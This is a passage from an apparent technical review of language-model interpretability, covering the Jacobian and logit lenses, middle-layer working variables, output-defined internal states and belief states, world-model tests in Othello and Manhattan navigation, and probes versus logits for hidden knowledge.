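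His own replication, however, had mixed results. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They reproduced the results for intermediates in another language and for misspelt words. Swaps in the naming task had a weak but positive effect, and the experiments on holding a concept in mind were moderately successful. But on questions with two factual steps, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate, and the experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed.

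Nanda attributes these failures to easy test questions, a weaker model or possible mistakes in the replication. For example, if a model stores France and Paris in closely related ways, changing one may change the other without a second step of reasoning. He may be right, but two-step recall, rhyme and arithmetic are the best evidence for working variables in Claude, where he had found the rhyme and arithmetic results hard to explain any other way. The Qwen results support the claim that a J-lens can find meaningful words in another model's middle layers, but give much weaker support to the claim that the model reasons with them.

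Other open models show similar results. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in the J-lens list from layer 22 to layer 24. The logit lens listed "spider" only after layer 26, along with "legs". The explainer does not include a swap in Gemma, so the example shows only that the word can be read from the middle layers.

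The J-lens can be only slightly better than the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks in the model Minerva-7B for suppressed tokens, roughly those that a layer contains but the model leaves out of its answer. Between 61% and 94% of the network's depth, the J-lens found them for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. The J-lens led by two to four prompts at every depth. In an informal test on GPT-2, with a J-lens fitted on up to 150 passages, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 may be too small to have such contents, or the J-lens may not suit it.

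Nobody has measured how often the J-lens lists a concept that plays no part in the computation. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them. He also expects errors to matter more in interventions than in reading, because strengthening an imprecise vector also strengthens its error. Gurnee and colleagues report that they cannot interpret the top tokens at some positions, and do not know whether these tokens are noise or content they failed to recognise. Even a list that makes sense does not show how its concepts relate to one another. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the statement that spiders have eight legs or to three separate thoughts.

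Such errors would be easier to find in a system whose hidden variables are known in advance. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses sequences from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process with unobserved states, to compare the directions that stand out in the J-lens with the directions that encode those states. This kind of test can distinguish errors in the lens from errors in interpreting it, though results from such a simple process may not carry over to a question about spiders.

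### Unfinished predictions or working variables

The view that middle layers contain unfinished predictions fits the logit lens results well. If each layer revises a guess about the next token, the guess should become readable before the last layer and improve with depth, and in the upper layers it does both. Experiments by Csordás and colleagues also seem to support this view, since the second half of a large Llama model mostly contributed to the current prediction. But a state can contribute to a prediction without being a rough guess at it, as when Opus 4.5 reaches 42 on its way to 49.

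The comparison of lenses also counts against this view. Through most of the network, the J-lens was worse at predicting the model's next token than the other two lenses, including the uncorrected logit lens. Yet on two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate answer changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector given by either of the other lenses. So the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that matter most to the computation that produces it.

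One could widen the view to include predictions of tokens further ahead, since the J-lens's average includes later positions. According to Nanda, versions of the lens restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests, so most of the measured advantage comes from later tokens. Some middle-layer contents are predictions of this kind. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5's middle layers contained "fight", which the model then used as the rhyme. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had also influenced the word before it.

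*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) suggests that the J-lens mixes the two kinds of content. The Jacobians it measures are largest where the source and target positions coincide, and along lines that belong to a few particular positions. It proposes excluding the cases where the positions coincide from the average, aiming to keep only the concepts.

An experiment on avoiding a word is hard to explain even on the wider view. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a country the sentence was *not* about. They then removed the J-lens vector for "France". In the late layers (75 to 92), this made the word less likely, as it should in any layer if the vector is an early version of the output "France". But when they removed it in earlier layers (38 to 54), the model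 could still name France when asked, and it failed to avoid France about five times as often as before, so the model was using the vector in those layers to avoid writing the word.

A defender could reply that the vector stands for what the model would say if asked, but that is no longer a prediction about the current text, and a working variable could have the same property. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the vector for "lightning" to the model's hidden states on a user's message asking it to detect an injected thought. The model reported lightning only when it had to name the thought.

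Alternatively, these may be working variables that many later steps can read. Nanda illustrates the idea with the basketball player Michael Jordan. When a model reaches the token "Jordan", the text that follows could depend on his sport or his city, so the model retrieves both and leaves them in the residual stream. Since many later steps may use "basketball", it is efficient to store the concept in the same direction for every basketball player.

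Gurnee and colleagues tested this sort of reuse by making the same swap in different questions. Replacing France with China changed the answers about capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Success rates varied widely, from 42 of 48 for countries to none of 48 for numbers. They also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. Switching these heads off reduced reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9% of trials. In ordinary text, it changed the most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

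By Harding's standard, the two-step swaps are good evidence of use. An intervention on the final hidden state can only change the scores directly, but after a swap from "spider" to "ant" in the middle of the network, later layers still have to compute how many legs an ant has. The country swaps also show that several different processes use the same state.

It is less clear why working variables should line up with words at all. Nanda suggests that the exact direction for a concept matters little as long as all the parts of the network that read and write it use the same one. On this account, whenever the model eventually has to write the word, training pulls the direction slightly towards that word's row in the unembedding. This pull accumulates, while other influences vary from text to text and cancel out. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a language model can act only by writing tokens,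 so a format close to the vocabulary needs little translation. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

The lens itself also exaggerates the match. It has one vector for each token, so it cannot list a concept that has no token of its own. In a transcript about blackmail it lists "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. To reach longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built another set of vectors from the average hidden state just before a word would naturally appear. With these they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they could not do with the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names. So there are working variables that the J-lens misses. (The new vectors sometimes skip ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does, probably because they too come from correlations.)

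The contents that can be read from a middle layer depend on the model's output vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed that a token for "what does it mean" appeared in the middle layers after ambiguous sentences. When they pushed the hidden states away from this and three similar tokens, Qwen recognised fewer puns and rhymed less often when continuing a poem. They chose the prompts by hand and call the results preliminary. If the finding holds up, reading the layers in an English vocabulary would have missed it, though an English-language model might have the same state.

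Models also use information that the J-space does not contain. Claude can wrap lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking the number of characters. Number words did not appear in the J-lens lists while it did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the count of the same passage, numbers appeared in the lists, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. After they swapped Spanish for French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in the language of a passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model therefore has a second way of tracking the language, which is harder to name.

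The working-variable view is the better account of Claude's middle layers, provided that "sayable" describes only the variables this instrument can find. In the last few layers, the two views are hard to tell apart because almost no computation remains before the scores. Gurnee and colleagues chose the boundary near layer 92 after looking at their measurements, and they concede that they have no principled definition of the difference between a working variable and a representation of the next word. Next-token predictions also sometimes appear in the middle layers.

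Researchers need the output vocabulary to find and name these states, but the states don't need it to affect the answer. Once a researcher has the vectors for "spider" and "ant", they could delete both words from the unembedding without changing how the middle layers run. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector would still change the answer from 8 to 6. The vocabulary may matter during training, however, because without words to predict, the model might never have represented the spider with that vector.

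## Defining the internal state by the outputs it would lead to

Anthropic's researchers found the "spider" state by looking inside the network. Mathematicians and physicists have long had a definition of internal state that uses only a system's outputs. Two histories put a system in the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every possible continuation. For a language model, a history is the text so far and a continuation is any text that might follow. If this definition were enough, an internal state would just be a summary of the outputs the model could still produce, and middle layers would have no special status.

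### Three versions of the definition

The oldest version comes from the theory of formal languages, where a language is simply a set of permitted strings. Two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if no ending can tell them apart:

$$s_1\sim s_2\iff\big(s_1x\in L\Leftrightarrow s_2x\in L\big)\ \text{for every ending } x$$

Suppose a language contains all strings of 0s and 1s that have an even number of 1s. Then "11" and "0110" are equivalent and belong to the same group, because any ending that gives one of them an odd number of 1s does the same to the other. The string "1" belongs to a different group. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, connects these groups with finite automata, which are machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a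 Generative Model* that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when there are finitely many groups, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per group. The even-number language therefore needs two states, whatever the machine is made of.

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how much a process's past reveals about its future, uses probabilities instead of permission. Two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ belong to the same causal state if

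$$P(f\mid h_1)=P(f\mid h_2)\quad\text{for every continuation } f$$

In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh used the same idea to store a state. Their predictive state representation is a list of probabilities for a few "tests", each a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow them. Every number in the list is a prediction about something observable, and if the tests are well chosen, the probability of any other test can be calculated from the list. A language model that only continues a text takes no separate actions, so its tests are possible continuations of the text.

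### Same next token, different future

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process simple enough to work out by hand. The process produces a 0, then a 1, then either a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who knows this rule starts reading at an unknown point.

If the observer reads "01", the random digit must come next, because no other point in the cycle produces a 0 followed by a 1. If the observer reads "10", two explanations are equally likely. Either the random digit was 0 and came after the fixed 1, or it was 1 and came before the fixed 0. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

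| Read so far | Next token is 0 | Next two are 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three histories give the same distribution for the next token, so a perfect model's logits would be the same after each. But if the next token is 0, an observer who had read "01" is certain that another 0 will follow, while one who had read "10" is certain that a 1 will follow.

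Two tests are enough for a predictive state representation of this process. Let $p$ be the probability that the next token is 0 and $q$ the probability that the next two are 00. These two numbers determine the probability of every other continuation. For example, the probability of 10 is $(1-p+q)/2$, which gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 for the three rows. The logits at one step determine $p$ but not $q$. The model's outputs together determine both, since anyone can find $q$ by appending a 0 to the text, running the model again and multiplying the two probabilities of 0. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that correctly identifies the permitted next tokens after every possible text also correctly identifies which longer continuations are permitted.

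Two contexts can produce the same logit vector and still lead to different outputs after further tokens. In a large language model, their normalised final hidden states would match too, since the logits normally determine that state. Whatever caused the later outputs to differ would have to be in lower layers, in the key-value cache or in the tokens themselves.

However, two texts hardly ever lead to exactly the same predictions in a trained model. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden states, and the output probabilities will normally differ at least slightly too. Under a strict reading of the definition, nearly every text would put the model in a different state. Anyone who applies the definition to a real network has to decide which differences in predictions are small enough to ignore.

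### Belief states in the residual stream

An observer of the three-step process can keep track of it with three probabilities, one for each step that might come next. This list is a belief state. After "01" it is (0, 0, 1), and after "10" it is (1/2, 1/2, 0). When a token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state $\eta$ into a new one:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

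The entries of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ are the probabilities of producing $x$ while moving from one step to another, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. If the description of the process contains no redundant steps, different belief states lead to different futures. Belief states are then the same as the states defined by outputs, and we can also plot them as points and measure distances between them.

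Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from such processes and looked for these points in the residual stream. The networks received only the tokens, and each had four layers with one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The researchers calculated the belief state an ideal observer would have after every possible input, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states.

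The Mess3 process has three unobserved states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The linear map recovered the fractal from the last layer, even when the researchers fitted it on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points all collapsed to the centre of the triangle. But for Mess3, belief states that lie far apart also give very different next-token predictions, so recovering the fractal does not show that the network kept any information beyond what it needs to predict the next token.

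A second process repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction, so it can test whether activations reflect belief states or only next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of states in the network's activations. Distances between the belief states themselves explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions.

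The researchers could not recover the belief states from the last layer or any other single layer, so they combined the activations of all layers to get this result. A regression on all layers has several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier, and the shuffling and held-out tests they describe concern Mess3, not this result. Still, their account predicts that the last layer will lose information about the belief states, since the unembedding does not need distinctions that do not affect the next token. The network had room to keep those distinctions there, because with only two tokens in the vocabulary, the logits depend on at most two of the final hidden state's 64 dimensions.

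Shai and colleagues argue that a network should keep such distinctions because two histories with the same next-token prediction may need different predictions a few tokens later, and a network that has lost the difference will then do worse. For a recurrent network, which carries the past forward only in its own state, this follows from a theorem. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so for transformers they offer the claim only as a hypothesis about all the layers at a position taken together. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) argues that, in theory, ordinary next-token training does not push a network to form belief states, and proposes an additional objective that trains the network to model how its own hidden states develop. The two claims are compatible. Small transformers did form belief states without the additional objective, but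 nothing guarantees that other models will.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extends the result to several kinds of network. Some of the processes it uses can be described more compactly with the mathematics of quantum theory than with ordinary probabilities, and for these the activations matched the more compact description. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm by which attention could perform the updates.

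None of this shows that a network uses its belief states. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether it does by changing those states. They generated sequences from two simple random machines, each of which reacts to the other's last output, and trained transformers to predict the combined sequence. The residual stream encoded the belief about each machine in a separate set of directions. They then replaced the belief about one machine with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. A mixture of the old and new beliefs led to intermediate predictions. However, they could not steer every process they tried in this way.

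### Testing for states from the outside

Games fit the definition well. In Othello, the board and the player to move determine every legal continuation, so two openings that lead to the same board put the game in the same state. As Shai and colleagues point out, this would explain why Othello-GPT came to represent the board. The experiments described earlier found the board in the model's activations, while Vafa and colleagues looked for it using only the outputs.

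The usual output test is to count how often a model's next move is legal. A variant of Connect-4 shows how little this can prove. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column that still has space is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because most differences between boards affect which moves are legal only much later in the game.

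Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, and the model passes if it allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. It takes the shortest continuations that are legal in the first state but not the second, and measures the share that the model allows after the first history but not the second.

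They applied the tests to the two original Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. They also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The training routes were shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, or random walks. A perfect model would score 1 on both tests.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction |
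|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All three Manhattan models chose a legal next turn almost every time. A linear probe on the last layer also identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases, with the highest figure for the random-walk model. That model's last layer therefore contained information about the current intersection, yet the model failed half of its compression tests, which check whether a model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. It passed all of them when Vafa and colleagues compared only single next turns, so that comparison misses the problem.

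The compression test is severe because a pair of histories fails if the model treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently. A model that errs on just 2% of continuations would pass only about 55% of the time, so a model that scores 0.50 may still be usually consistent. But the synthetic Othello model shows that a transformer can pass, and models with higher scores also perform better after unexpected moves. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model's share was still 97% when they replaced half its turns. In Othello, replacing 10% of moves reduced the championship model's share of valid games to 5%, compared with 97% for the synthetic model.

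Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to large language models available at the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, while the best score, from a version of Qwen 1.5, was 0.53.

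In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how models use their states to learn something new. They gave each board position in Othello an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other games. The transformer that had already learned Othello gave the same label to games with the same board 70% of the time, compared with 71% for an untrained transformer. When the models confused different boards, those boards tended to have the same legal next moves. Similarly, models trained further to draw the whole board often drew it incorrectly, but with the correct set of legal moves.

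This seems to conflict with the exclusive-or experiment, in which distinctions irrelevant to the next token survived. But that experiment used a regression, which can find a distinction anywhere in the activations, including one that further training would not pick up. The networks also had very different tasks, and an Othello model has to distinguish far more boards than the 36 belief states in the exclusive-or experiment. According to Vafa and colleagues, other researchers who looked inside an Othello model found "bags of heuristics" rather than one coherent model of the board.

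A similar mismatch appeared in a physics experiment. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, but after further training to predict forces, its force predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

These tests need a known set of states. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the true system be a finite automaton. In chess, its method searches for legal sequences of moves after which the model makes an illegal one. Finding one such sequence proves that the model's outputs don't always follow the rules, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they do.

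### The table of all futures

Nobody has a list of the true states of English. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study the output function of ordinary language models without one. They arrange it as a table with a row for every history $h$ and a column for every pair of a future $f$ and a token $z$:

$$\mathcal L_{h,(f,z)}=\text{logit of } z \text{ after } h \text{ followed by } f$$

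The average logit is also subtracted from each entry. A complete row would contain everything the model would predict after a given history, so it is the output-based state written as numbers. The table behind the softmax bottleneck had columns only for the next token, and the limit on its rank does not carry over to this larger table.

Golowich and colleagues found that the larger table also has approximately low rank, so most rows are close to weighted sums of a limited number of others. The three-step process gives a simple example, with probabilities in place of logits. In the last four columns of the table of continuations, the row for "nothing" is exactly one third of the row for "01" plus two thirds of the row for "10". The same weights work for continuations of any length.

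The measurements used parts of the table with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, and usually the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The table's singular values, which measure the importance of successive dimensions, fell roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is the rank of the dimension. For OLMo-7B, an open model, $\alpha$ was about 0.54. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions gives a fixed accuracy however large the table becomes, but below 0.5 the number has to grow with the table. An untrained OLMo model had an $\alpha$ of about 0.37, so training creates the pattern. However, 0.54 is only just above the threshold, and the full table is exponentially large, so nobody can check all of it.

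Golowich and colleagues also used these weighted sums to write text. They expressed one Wikipedia passage as a weighted sum of others, ran the model on those other passages, and chose each new token from the weighted sum of the resulting logits. The continuations were coherent. When they computed the weights from next-token logits alone, the first new token was still good, but later ones were significantly worse. So in a real language model too, one logit vector per history leaves out information about the future that the wider table contains.

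If the rank is exactly $d$, the model is equivalent to a much simpler machine whose state is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers:

$$z_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}(B_t\,x_{t-1}),\qquad x_t=A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}$$

Each token $z_t$ selects a matrix $A$ that updates the state, and another matrix $B$ turns the state into logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on the same equivalence and notes that logits have much more of this low-rank structure than raw probabilities do. So for a model with exactly low rank, one could construct a compact internal state from outputs alone. But that state would belong to the newly constructed model, and the original transformer might not contain those numbers in any layer.

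### Same outputs, different insides

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. The machine could pass as an intelligent speaker for as long as the stored conversations last, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up answers its programmers worked out beforehand.

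A similar table could store a language model's logits for every possible prompt. It would distinguish the same histories as the model, its logit matrix would have the same rank, and it would get the same scores on all of Vafa and colleagues' tests except those that involve further training. But it would have a separate entry for every history, even for two histories with identical futures, so nothing in it would correspond to the state they share. Changing one entry would affect predictions after only one history, whereas in a network with a shared belief state, changing the layers that read that state would affect predictions after every history that leads to it.

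In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model by a network's internal activations. They require that a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the state of the world from the activations, and that no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. In their view, a program that looks up tic-tac-toe positions in a table would have no model of the game, even though it would predict every position perfectly.

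Defenders of the output-based definition can reply that no lookup table could store a language model's outputs for every input. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A network of ordinary size that predicts well on new texts must therefore reuse parts of its computation. Good predictions from a network of limited size are evidence of shared computation, but they do not show what form it takes.

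Even small networks can solve the same problem in different ways. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly but, unlike the trained networks, does not represent the belief states linearly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single stream of tokens that combined five independent processes. A network could track all combinations of the five jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes ten. Both encodings allow exactly the same predictions, so no test of the outputs could tell them apart. The trained transformer's activations settled into about ten dimensions, even though it had room for more.

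Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) found a more striking contrast in small networks that each draw one picture by computing the colour of each pixel from its coordinates. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by the standard method to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced practically identical pictures but represented them very differently inside. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained networks, changing weights mostly distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured, because the network handles one feature in several disconnected places, and entangled, because unrelated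 features share the same parts. They suspect that large models have the same defect, but they directly compared only these small networks.

These differences show up only when someone changes the weights. One could widen the definition to include the outputs a system would give after such a change or after further training, as Vafa and colleagues did with their arbitrary labels. But then the result depends on more than the outputs of the unchanged system. Block's table could learn a new label for one game without changing its answer for any other, but training a transformer on one game can change its answers for many others because the games share weights.

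The output-based definition settles which distinctions a system tracks, which information alone could not do, as the vowel example showed. A model whose predictions never depend on the number of vowels in a prompt does not track that number in this sense. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns only distinctions that sometimes improve its next-token predictions. The definition fits their argument well if the improvement may come many tokens later. It may be enough for interpretationists, who judge a system's beliefs by its behaviour, but it does not specify which internal states (vehicles) carry each distinction, how they encode it, or which parts of the system use it.

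None of the four test cases is guaranteed to contain the whole state. The chosen token is a single index, the logit vector can omit differences that appear later, and in a large model the final hidden state omits whatever the logits omit. A middle-layer activation can contain such differences, but in the exclusive-or network the belief state was spread over several layers. The full text always determines the state, because it determines the network's other activations, but it also distinguishes many histories that the definition treats as the same.

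## Whether hidden layers know more than the logits

A middle layer can contain differences that the current logits omit. Researchers often make the stronger claim that language models know more than they show. The usual evidence is that a probe finds the right answer in a model's hidden states while the model writes a wrong one. If hidden layers regularly contained knowledge that the logits lacked, that would be a good reason to treat hidden layers as special.

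Suppose a model writes "yes" when the right answer is "no". A researcher can compare a probe with the written word, a probe with the logits for "yes" and "no", or those logits with the written word. If the logits are more accurate than the word, the information was lost after the layers had finished, in the step that turns logits into a token. Only a probe that beats the logits could show that hidden layers contain something the logits lack. Beating the written word isn't enough, because the logits might beat it too.

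### Ranking answers in two ways

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a precise form. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well some score derived from the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be the score. Then

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

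where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. (Whether a good ranking amounts to belief is a separate matter.) One of their questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs. Ranked by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write each answer, three pairs came out right, so $K_q$ was 0.375. Ranked by a probe on its hidden states, all eight did.

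A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it may also use intermediate computations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance would explain. They tried three external scores. The first two were the probability of writing the answer and that probability adjusted for length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer and asked it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The internal score came from a linear probe that they trained on about 2,000 other questions, using the layer that did best on a separate set.

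They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe's $K$ was higher than that of the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative difference was 40% (for example, an increase from 0.50 to 0.70). It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

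In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. In those cases the probe cannot simply have been recognising answers that the model finds probable, because an answer that never turns up in 1,000 samples is improbable. Its training set could have taught it to do that, since the right answers were the model's own first choices and the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling.

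Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True), the best external score in every case, from only the logits for "A" and "B", so it ranks answers by the difference between them. Their experiment therefore compares a probe trained on a whole hidden state with an untrained score based on two logits.

Taken literally, their definition requires more than that, because a probe has to beat *every* external score. The full set of probabilities normally determines the normalised final hidden state, so any linear probe on that state would count as external and could never reveal hidden knowledge. A middle-layer probe could reveal it, but only if the definition limits how much computation an external score may use. Without a limit, an external score could be a complicated function that reconstructs the prompt from the probabilities and looks up the answer.

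### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, make all three comparisons on the same trials. They used 30 patterns of logical proof, each written out in 20 topics, for 600 arguments. They paired every true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single change of meaning, usually a negation. The model read the premises and one conclusion, then had to answer YES or NO as to whether the conclusion followed.

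Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, said YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. For the logits, Villuri and colleagues used the margin, which is the score of YES minus the score of NO:

$$m=z_{\text{YES}}-z_{\text{NO}}=(w_{\text{YES}}-w_{\text{NO}})\cdot h$$

If the model must choose between the two words and always picks the more probable one, it outputs YES whenever $m$ is above zero. To judge the ranking separately from this cut-off, they used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

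A model can rank valid conclusions above invalid ones in most cases and still answer at chance. Suppose that in six trials the margins are 6, 5 and 3 for valid conclusions and 4, 2 and 1 for invalid ones. All six are positive, so the model always answers YES and is right half the time. But if each valid conclusion is paired with each invalid one, the valid one has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With a cut-off of 4.5 instead of 0, the model would get five of the six trials right.

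The real results for Qwen3-0.6B were close to this. The margin's AUC was 0.887, but the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none was negative. For each of the 30 proof patterns, Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off using the other 29 and tested it on that pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The table compares three sizes of Qwen3; the differences in the last row were calculated from unrounded figures.

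| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the best probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Most of the information missing from the smallest model's written answers was therefore already in its logits. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's for a different reason. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. Using the margin also avoids this problem. Comparing a probe only with the written answers would have made both the smallest model and the 8B model seem to have a great deal of hidden knowledge.

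Subtracting the median margin corrected the cut-off just as well as fitting a new one, and it requires only knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect, moving the average margin almost exactly to zero and raising accuracy to about 81%, while the ranking of the trials stayed broadly the same. Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, while the ranking changed much less.

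When a model's written answers are no better than chance, they distinguish three diagnoses. The verdict is miscalibrated if the margin ranks the trials well but its values fall on one side of the cut-off, which can be fixed by adjusting one number. It is concealed if a probe ranks the trials well but the margin ranks them at close to chance (near 0.5), and fixing this requires access to the hidden states. It is absent if neither the probe nor the margin can rank the trials.

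A second task gives an example of "absent" information. The model has to judge a claim about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. The 0.6B model again always answered YES. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost no information to find. With two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. That gap of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, which suggests that middle layers may add the most when a model has only partly solved a problem.

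The three diagnoses don't cover everything. When Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Moving the cut-off cannot fix this, but reversing the sign would, and neither change requires hidden states. "Absent" also means only that no linear probe at any layer found the verdict, so a different kind of probe might still find it.

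The test bed is also limited to synthetic English texts and models no larger than 8B. Some false conclusions look implausible even without the premises. When the premises were removed, a probe on the 0.6B model still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 on the full text. For false conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, it scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 on the full text, so the probe did depend on the argument in those cases.

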